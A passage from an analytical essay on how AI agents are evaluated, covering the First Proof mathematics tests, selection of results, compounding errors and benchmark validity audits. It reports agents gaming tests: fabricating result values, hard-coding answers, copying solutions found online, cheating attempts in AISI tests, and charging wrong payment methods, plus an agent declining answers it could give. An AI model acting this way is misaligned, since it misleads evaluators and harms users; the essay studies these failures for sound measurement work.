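One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt. The others were scaffolds from academic teams: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA (Tao was among its leaders), and Momus from Princeton. The four systems produced 39 solutions. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and 7 of the 10 problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus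 on one.

The software library behind ProofCouncil lets a person take the place of any model (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, *ProofCouncil*, 2026). The program pauses, shows the person the task, and continues with their answer. A reader who saw only the finished proof could not tell whether a mathematician had stood in for a model. The organisers could rule this out because they ran the code themselves and published it with the logs.

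The organisers rated autonomy in this batch "near-guaranteed". Each solution had to be a working document in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. After the runs, Abouzaid and colleagues made what they call a good-faith effort to fix minor errors that stopped a file from compiling. This counts as an intervention under the strict rule, but they disclosed it, and fixing a missing bracket doesn't change the mathematics.

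These controls also limited which systems could take part, because First Proof accepted only publicly available models and only scaffolds whose code it could publish. Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was then unreleased. Readers can be much surer who did the work in June than in February, but the June results do not cover some of the strongest systems of the time.

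### The October batch

For the third batch, First Proof (2026) kept the main rules and tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, giving each 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil, which now used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra without a scaffold solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the academic scaffold MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the openly downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

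This time referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lose points. A solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, and a system that submitted nothing scored zero. Siege declined five of the ten problems. If a person quietly discards an agent's bad answers, the agent looks more dependable than it is. Negative scoring gives the agent a reason to discard them itself, so the result also reflects its ability to do so.

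| | February 2026 | May–June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who judged the proofs | Mathematicians, in informal online discussion | Expert referees, blind | Expert referees, blind |
| Most problems solved by one entrant | 6 (Google, best of two versions) | 6 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
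| Problems solved by at least one entrant | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

The table is an imperfect measure of progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. There was also no verification of how much people helped with the February results.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

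Google's two versions of Aletheia show that people can influence a score without intervening in a run. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) provides a starker example. It describes a system that devises machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. Its developers submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

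*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody modified the ideas, code or text of these three papers, so each came from an unattended run. But the report also describes them as "selected for submission", so the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that had passed that selection. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The developers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

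Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) how selection could go much further. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one success is 27% with three submissions and 88% with twenty. Luck in peer review makes this easier. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

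People had a more direct role in the success of Zochi, a research system from the company Intology. Intology reported that a Zochi paper had been accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. Any of these can decide whether a paper is accepted. For example, a good reply to a referee may rescue a paper that was heading for rejection. The acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi and its human helpers working together, and outsiders can't tell whether the paper would have been accepted without that help.

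Tao returned to the subject in a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, summarised in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. He observed that developers announce their successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the extent of human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom compare an announced success to a numerator without a denominator.

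To count failed attempts as well as successes, they chose 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave all of them to five AI models, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. A computer checked every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none. These scores show how often the models succeed on that budget when someone else chooses the problems and reports every attempt. They do not show that open problems are out of AI's reach, since AI had already resolved several well-known ones by then.

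### When nobody may repair a fault

If people have to stay out, a technical fault can ruin a result that an engineer could have saved quickly. In June, ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors for longer than the program's time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model at its core, earned that grade on Problem 6, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem.

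The organisers write in a footnote to their report that ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 came from "a separate retry", without explaining who or what started it. If only ChatGPT got a second chance, the official scores of six for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT understate ProofCouncil's lead. Schmitt and colleagues leave the problem out for both systems, which makes the score six to four. If ProofCouncil had also been able to retry and had succeeded, the score would have been seven to five, which is also a lead of two problems rather than one.

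First Proof's October announcement credits ProofCouncil with a total of nine correct answers, two more than in the previous batch. That implies seven in June, not six, so that count may include the solution that never arrived.

Momus's developers also reported that at least four of its calls to the model showed signs of a timeout or a similar fault, which corrupted the runs. The program's score of one out of ten correctly records what it delivered that day, but is a poor estimate of how well it does mathematics.

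Whether such a fault should count against a system depends on what the test is for. It clearly should in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research, organised this contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for building such systems. This software supports services such as healthcare and energy, where a defence that stops working overnight is of little use.

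*PatchIsland* (2026), which presents a method for automatic repair, explains that under this rule teams could no longer interact with their systems once they had installed them on the contest's cloud machines. The organisers kept assigning new software projects while the systems ran, so a single fault could stop a system from working on any later project. People were involved again only after the run, when the organisers checked the submitted repairs by hand. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a finalist's account of its system, explains that the organisers held three unscored rounds before the scored final to give teams a chance to find such faults.

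First Proof was not meant to measure reliability in that sense, and a server failure at OpenAI is not evidence of how well an agent can prove theorems. An automatic retry rule for server errors, applied to all four systems, would have treated ProofCouncil and ChatGPT alike without anyone intervening in a run. If no such rule can cover a fault, there is a case for letting a person fix it and reporting the help.

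### Does the help just move to before the launch?

A sceptic could reply that people still help, but before the run instead of during it. ProofCouncil's preparation for the June test supports this view. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from mathematicians, added three published Erdős problems, and ran their system on all 33, first in three single-problem trials and then in three batches of ten. Between batches they fixed bugs and changed prompts. They also raised the limit on rounds of revision from 10 to 200, and mathematicians sent comments on 21 of the solutions. At about $213 per problem, the rehearsals cost roughly $7,000, more than twice the $3,186 it cost to run ProofCouncil on the test itself.

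OpenAI's entry, by contrast, consisted of the model and a six-sentence prompt, and its run cost $117. ProofCouncil's better score therefore reflects months of human work and 27 times as much spending on computation, differences that the rule against intervention did nothing to reduce.

But work done before the launch differs from help during a run in two ways. First, users receive the results of that work. Anyone who downloads ProofCouncil gets the improved prompts and the fixed bugs, but not a mathematician to rescue failed proofs. A score that includes the tuning therefore still describes a system other people can use.

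The other difference is that a helper during the run can respond to the particular problem. Problem 3 in the June batch was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted random sums holds. Its contributors had recorded beforehand that the main novelty of their proof was noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. ProofCouncil never made the link. Its solution still passed, but the referees noted that the link would have led it to a published result covering further cases. A mathematician watching the run could have supplied the key idea by naming the conjecture, which nobody tuning the prompts in May could have done without knowing the problem.

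This argument holds only for unseen tasks, which is why First Proof uses unpublished problems. Contributors to the second batch also had to agree not to discuss their problems with any AI system before the announcement, except through services that keep no data. But each set works only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a later test of another scaffold, Ansatz, on the October problems, after their solutions were public. The researchers withheld the solutions and kept the system offline, but readers have to take those precautions on trust, as they did in February.

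Because ProofCouncil's code is published, a reader can search its prompts for advice that seems tailored to one problem, or run the same program on new problems to see whether it still succeeds. The AI Cyber Challenge also required finalists to release their systems. When a third party runs the test, the developers cannot intervene during a run or leave out results they dislike.

None of these rules limits how much work goes into a system before the test. First Proof set no limit on how many tokens a system could use, and a team with more money and more helpful colleagues can do more practice runs. Adamczewski and Bloom go further and run every model in the same published scaffold with the same budget, so developers have no scaffold of their own to tune. But a common scaffold may suit some models better than others, as GPT-4o's sudden fall behind GPT-3.5-Turbo suggested. An evaluator comparing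 models has reason to accept that risk, but a test for someone deciding whether to use ProofCouncil should measure the system with its months of tuning included.

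## What does testing a whole task add to testing its parts?

First Proof tested whole proofs, and one false step can ruin a proof however good the other steps are. One mistake can also ruin many other long tasks, so an agent can be good at every kind of step and still rarely complete the whole task.

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps, that is about 36% at p = 0.95 and 67% at p = 0.98. To complete the task 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, even 99.9% per step gives only a 37% chance.

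*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build software by instructing an agent, comes close to this pattern. An agent builds 17 web products through 241 feature requests, and each product is graded only when finished. A second agent then works through 544 test plans in a browser, and a product passes only if all its plans succeed. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. With an average of 32 plans per product, the formula predicts about 52%.

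Across three releases of one model family, the share of working builds on the benchmark's public products rose from 3% to 53%. Under the formula, with 32 plans per product, that increase requires the score on individual plans to rise only from about 90% to 98%. Someone who followed only the plan score would have seen a modest improvement and missed that the models went from almost never delivering a working product to doing so about half the time.

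### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but real errors are often neither. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right on 20-step tasks makes an average of one error per task. It finishes no tasks if it makes exactly one error in each, and 19 out of every 20 if the errors all fall in one task. The same average step score can therefore occur with any completion rate from 0 to 95%.

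Agents also fix some of their mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and fixes a share c of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)c. An agent that starts at 95% per step and fixes 60% of its errors reaches 98%, which raises its chance of finishing 20 steps from 36% to 67%.

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair of this kind. It reconstructs 11 professional projects, such as an audit and a loan refinancing, in which later subtasks use the agent's own earlier files, including any mistakes. In a forensic accounting project, an agent running Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook of transactions and scored zero on that subtask. The formula would have counted the project as failed at the second step, but the agent noticed the gap during the next subtask and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows. Its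 final score of 84.1 out of 100 was the highest of any system on that project.

An early error can also do more damage than the formula accounts for. In a due diligence project, new feedback corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. An agent running the model GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a note but left the old amount in the schedule it used for later calculations. Those calculations would be wrong even if the agent did each one correctly.

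All seven systems that Liu and colleagues tested scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on their subtasks. The gap reflects more than accumulated errors, because the final grading also covers requirements that belong to no single subtask, such as whether the files are consistent and whether the client could act on them. In the forensic project, the Claude agent's files were perfectly consistent, but the package scored only 60 for acceptance. One reason was that it did not make clear enough how the report should go from review to issue, a fault that tests of separate subtasks would miss.

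### Everyday projects and freelance projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. The agents work in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later stages depend on the agent's earlier decisions, calculations and files. Automatic checkers compare the state of the services and the agent's files with an average of 195 criteria per project.

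The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks in a minimal scaffold and 38.5% in a more elaborate one. No combination of model and scaffold completed a whole project. This result adds less to the subtask scores than it appears to, because at 38.5% per subtask, the formula gives less than a 1% chance of completing a project with five subtasks. The sample of 32 projects is also so small that an agent able to complete 5% of such projects would still complete none of them about a fifth of the time.

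A comparison within the benchmark is more informative. Chua scored some of the subtasks both alone and inside complete projects, using the same criteria, and agents did substantially worse inside the projects. Multiplying together an agent's results on every isolated subtask would therefore overestimate how well it does on the whole project. The drop could come from the agent's earlier mistakes or from difficulty keeping track of a long history, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

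Agents have done better on another test of whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

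The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

Between October and July, the models improved, but the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, also adopted stronger scaffolds and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until this critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The critic adds error correction to the scaffold, and the run still involves no person.

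The July results also count against a simple link between length and failure. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Human hours are a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs, so these results make the formula hard to apply to varied work but do not refute it.

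The gap between no completed projects on HandsOffBench and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index has several likely causes, including the standard for success. If a completed project in HandsOffBench has to meet all of its roughly 195 criteria, an agent that met each one independently 99% of the time would complete about one project in seven. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index make a single judgement about the whole project, which took 11.4 minutes on average in the original study. They can disregard a blemish that no client would mind, but they can also miss a serious fault.

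A checklist isn't always the stricter method. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists and found that work, especially in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every submission failed, which makes agreement easy. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

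The two benchmarks also differ in the work they involve. A freelance project in the index comes with one brief and all its materials at the start, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve dealing with a client or working in a team. The everyday projects require an agent to carry information through a chain of applications, where an early choice limits later ones. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running the same model in the same scaffold on both benchmarks.

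### Finding where a run broke

A final mark doesn't show where a run went wrong. An agent that fails a HandsOffBench project may have misread the first request or mistyped a figure in the last file. When most runs fail, a pass rate also doesn't distinguish well between agents. Scores at the launch of the Remote Labor Index ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, a difference of about four projects.

Mazeika and colleagues dealt with the second problem by showing evaluators two agents' work on the same project and asking which was closer to acceptable. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus, the best agent, scored 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. The 98-point gap means evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time. These ratings can show progress among agents that fail almost everything,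 but they don't show where the agents fail.

Partial credit gives an agent a share of the marks for the requirements it meets. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) describes two benchmarks, AutomationBench and Workspace-Bench, that report partial credit alongside a strict pass rate. The two measures can differ widely. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%, which apparently includes credit for incomplete work. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but had a lower score, although a one-task lead could easily be luck.

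With partial credit, the score no longer shows whether anyone could use the result. In DeliverBench, every system scored highest on completeness, which averaged 75.8, while usability averaged 54.4. Agents thus earned marks for work that covered what the client had asked for but that the client would struggle to use. Liu and colleagues limit the problem by setting a project's final score to zero if it has certain fatal faults. But the evaluator then has to decide which faults are fatal and how much every other requirement counts, and different weights would give a different score.

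Checkpoints let an evaluator grade the work at set stages. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests agents on finding and carrying out a user's outstanding tasks in a simulated workplace. The 17 models tested scored between 0.23 and 0.70 overall, and the stage grades show that they failed for different reasons. Weaker models mostly failed to find the right tasks. Models in the middle found them but often stopped before doing them, and the strongest failed mainly while doing them, most often when operating business systems. A developer could use the stage grades to decide what to fix, but an overall score of 0.40 would not be enough for that.

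Checkpoints restrict the agent, because the evaluator has to define the stages in advance. An agent that takes a different but valid route may lose marks, as may one that makes a mistake and later repairs it. The Claude agent's zero for the missing workbook stayed in its subtask average even after it rebuilt the file. If the evaluator also hands out the stages one by one, as Liu and colleagues do, the agent no longer has to work out how to divide up the project. Checkpoints also take a lot of work to write. Of the 4,313 distinct criteria in DeliverBench, 3,828 were written for individual subtasks.

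A checkpoint may show where an error became visible without showing what caused it. To test whether an earlier stage caused a later failure, an evaluator can restart the agent from a correct intermediate state. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) did this with coding agents that take over an existing software project. The agents must work out from a long conversation history which requirements still apply, then make a requested change. Given the full history, they delivered a complete result 4.95% of the time. Supplying the correct requirements raised the rate only to 8.11%.

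When the agents were given the correct requirements, their software still built in 96.4% of cases and passed the checks on existing features in 91%, but the requested change passed its tests in only 9%. Most of the failures came from writing the change, so misread requirements were not the main obstacle. Neither the original 4.95% result nor a checkpoint on the requirements alone would have shown how little correct requirements could help.

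Restarting an agent from a correct state removes its own mistakes, so the test cannot show whether the agent would have noticed and repaired them. Someone also has to prepare that state for each restart, and where several states would be acceptable, the choice may favor some agents. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes a related test in which a model continues work that has already begun and is graded on the requirements that apply from that point. The result depends partly on the quality of the earlier work.

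If an evaluator sees an agent fail and replaces its faulty file with a correct one, that counts as intervention under the rule for unattended runs. Restarts from a corrected file should therefore be planned in advance as a separate test, and their results should not count toward the end-to-end score.

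## What do a pass and a fail show?

The score for a whole project or a single subtask is a count of passes, and any individual pass or fail can mislead. An agent can pass without the ability the test is meant to measure, or fail for reasons unrelated to that ability.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy result. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Each condition can fail in either direction, which gives four kinds of error.

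| | Pass without the ability | Fail despite the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the task | The agent finds the answer online | A crashed browser stops the agent |
| Fault in the grader | The tests miss a bug in the agent's code | The grader rejects "96.12" because it expects "96.124991…" |

The researchers turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. In τ-bench's airline tasks, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks only that the bookings stay the same, so a program that never replies passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent that used GPT-4o.

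OSWorld, a test of computer use, had the opposite problem. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. The leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 points too low as a result.

### How the HAL team read its transcripts

A score doesn't show which passes and fails are genuine, so Kapoor and colleagues examined the transcripts from their HAL runs. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model (here GPT-5) reads transcripts and flags those that match a written description of a behaviour. They gave it 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks: CORE-Bench, the τ-bench airline tasks, AssistantBench (questions that take a lot of web research) and SciCode (scientific programming). They excluded τ-bench from the main counts, which left 1,634 transcripts from 36 pairs of model and scaffold.

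Each description, or rubric, covered one of six things: breaking an instruction, misusing a tool, correcting an earlier mistake, checking an answer, meeting a barrier in the environment, and taking a shortcut. The team started with simple questions and refined them into decision rules, which differed between benchmarks. For example, to count as checking its answer on SciCode, an agent had to write its own test and pass it. On AssistantBench, it had to confirm the key facts with a second, independent source.

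People then hand-checked samples of the flagged transcripts. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 such flags on τ-bench, and all 31 flags for checking an answer on CORE-Bench. These rates measure how often a flag was right, but not how many cases Docent missed. The team didn't hand-check any flags for barriers or shortcuts in this exercise, although those two rubrics matter most for telling whether a pass or a fail is genuine. HAL's counts of barriers and shortcuts are therefore less certain than the high agreement rates suggest.

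### Passes without the ability

On AssistantBench, Docent found eight cases in which an agent had encountered the reference answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on the Hugging Face website or in a research paper. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes how the benchmark's dataset appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's web search results, and the agent opened the page and found the answer. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued without the answer it had found in one run, and GPT-4.1 did the same in another. An evaluator who marked all eight cases as fails would therefore have been wrong about some of them.

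Agents on CORE-Bench are supposed to run a paper's code and report the results. After failing to get a script to work, DeepSeek V3 wrote invented values into the file. When asked about a graph, an agent running o4-mini read the axis label from the source code without producing the graph. This is a sensible way to find a label and may well give the right answer, but it isn't evidence that the agent can reproduce a paper.

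Evaluators often find it hard to tell whether a model "knew" it was cheating, but NIST argues that this doesn't matter for measurement, because a solution that violates the evaluator's intent keeps the test from measuring what it was built to measure. In transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found that GPT-5 used a solution it had found online three times and o3 did so once. It found no such cases for the other models it tested.

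More recent models also do this. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. In its cybersecurity tests, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some attempts presumably failed, so these rates are not the share of passes that were false. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so an evaluator can't assume a stronger model needs less checking.

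Some false passes involve no misbehaviour by the agent. The τ-bench scaffold that the HAL team withdrew came from the benchmark's official repository, and it showed the model a few worked examples before each task. The team had spent about $1,000 before it learned, through Docent, that the file of examples contained tasks from the test.

Leaks during training are harder to detect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the Django project whose tests require a setting named "edit_only", which the bug report does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included the possibility that the setting was added around Django 4.1, which is information from the project's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini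 3 Flash, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. The written reasoning revealed the leak in the Django case, but a model that recalled a fix without mentioning its source would leave a transcript much like that of a model that had worked it out.

Most benchmarks would not stop an agent that tried to exploit them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. This shows how exploitable the benchmarks are, but not how many published scores are wrong.

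### Code that passes but nobody would accept

An agent can also earn a misleading pass without cheating, if the tests check less than the reader of the score assumes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online. In the remaining runs, the agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

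Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about passing work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each passing submission, while the original tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. A pass in this study therefore indicated useful progress but not finished work.

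METR's larger 2026 study, in which maintainers rejected about half of the passing fixes, used stricter methods. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, the one fault that all four passing submissions had shared in 2025. The results hardly changed when METR also counted fixes that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

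The reasons for rejection matter more here than the total. A pass is still good evidence that the agent can repair the bug when a maintainer rejects the fix over its style, but it is false when the bug is still there. The reasons also differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many fixes went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality, and the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than Anthropic's models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old, so current agents may do better.

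### Fails despite the ability

Kapoor and colleagues write that agents encountered at least one environmental barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Their detailed figures are somewhat higher for two of the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

Typical barriers were a crashed browser, a missing file, or a software package that the agent needed but could not install. In the AssistantBench row, almost all runs with a barrier failed, largely because of how that benchmark's rubric defines a barrier. The rubric flags one only if the run ended without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed.

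Under the rubric for the other two benchmarks, Docent should flag a barrier only if the agent could not get past it. But it flagged one in 28% of the SciCode runs that solved at least one subtask and in 11% of the successful CORE-Bench runs. Either Docent misjudged these barriers or the agents found another way to succeed. Either way, a barrier flagged in a failed run does not prove that the barrier caused the failure, because the agent might have gone wrong later anyway. To find out, the team would have had to restore each run to the point where the agent met the barrier, remove the barrier and let the agent continue, which they could not afford.

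Agents do often recover from trouble. On CORE-Bench, runs in which the agent corrected an earlier mistake succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. The rates were 76% and 52% on AssistantBench, and 48% and 31% on SciCode. Agents that checked their answers also did better, by 13% to 87% in relative terms. These are correlations, and may arise partly because easier tasks leave more room to correct and check. Kirgis puts the gain from allowing an agent five more steps at only 3%, so in this sample a slightly higher step limit would have turned few fails into passes.

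AssistantBench's instruction not to guess produced errors in both directions. Claude Opus 4.1 followed it closely and sometimes declined to answer even after finding the information it needed, because it was not sure that the information was sufficient. This lowered its accuracy. Other agents ignored the instruction and benefited from guessing based on common patterns. The scaffold also had its own way of declining, which was to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. When an agent did this and explained what was missing, the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

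Fails also vary in how much harm they would do outside a test. A web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card number. In the simulated airline bookings of τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and GPT-5 also used the wrong payment method for a purchase. Kapoor and colleagues say that agents "often" did such things, but they list eight examples and give no rate. All eight come from the scaffold with the leaked test data. The leak invalidates that scaffold's scores, but it doesn't account for the wrong charges.

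### How CORE-Bench came to be "solved"

Anthropic reported the combined effect of all the changes that raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 95%. The HAL team's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), separates them. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who reported the grading faults, ran it in Anthropic's coding scaffold, Claude Code, where it scored 78% with the original grader. Corrections to the grading added the remaining 17 points, so about two thirds of the increase came from the scaffold.

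Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists another result, 33% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, so the same model scored 33%, 42% and 78% on the same tasks with the same grader. Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. The HAL team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

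The grading faults came from a reasonable procedure. When the team built the benchmark, they ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to a single point, and an answer with different rounding failed. Other tasks had instructions that an agent could validly read in more than one way. The team regraded Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and accepted all of them. They also removed a ninth task, because it relied on a dataset that was no longer online. The score went from 35 out of 45 to 42 out of 44. (Thirty-five plus eight is 43, so the published figures are off by one task somewhere.)

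These faults had gone unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because wrongly rejected answers were then a small share of all fails. Suppose a grader rejects one correct answer in six. An agent that solves 20 tasks out of 100 loses about three, which make up 4% of its fails. An agent that solves 96 loses 16, which make up 80% of its fails. Wrongly accepted answers, however, affect weak agents more. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in twenty, the weaker agent gets four undeserved passes on top of its 20 real ones, while the stronger agent gets almost none. An evaluator with little time should therefore check the fails of strong agents and the passes of weak ones.

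The announcement of the CORE-Bench correction describes a review of the tasks Opus 4.5 had failed but mentions no review of the 35 it had passed. HAL's earlier analysis had found other agents guessing and hard-coding answers on the same benchmark. If a few of the 35 passes were unearned, the corrected score of 95% is too high. The HAL leaderboard now shows the automatic and manual scores side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changed the score.

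"Solved" also applies only to the benchmark. CORE-Bench leaves out papers whose code takes 45 minutes or more to run, and it tests particular results instead of the whole paper. The team had kept a set of papers private until an agent passed 80%, and announced that they would now open it for testing.

### What audits of coding benchmarks found

OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified in much the same way. From the 500 tasks, it selected 138 that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

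In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it handles). The tests load a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

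OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share comes to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

METR got a very different result on the same benchmark. Maintainers reviewed a sample of fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected valid fix for only one task. With a sample that small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%. The two results also cover different kinds of fails. METR's sample came from a study that included older and weaker models, most of whose fails were probably deserved, whereas OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed.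 The arithmetic for CORE-Bench suggests that wrong rejections are concentrated in tasks like these.

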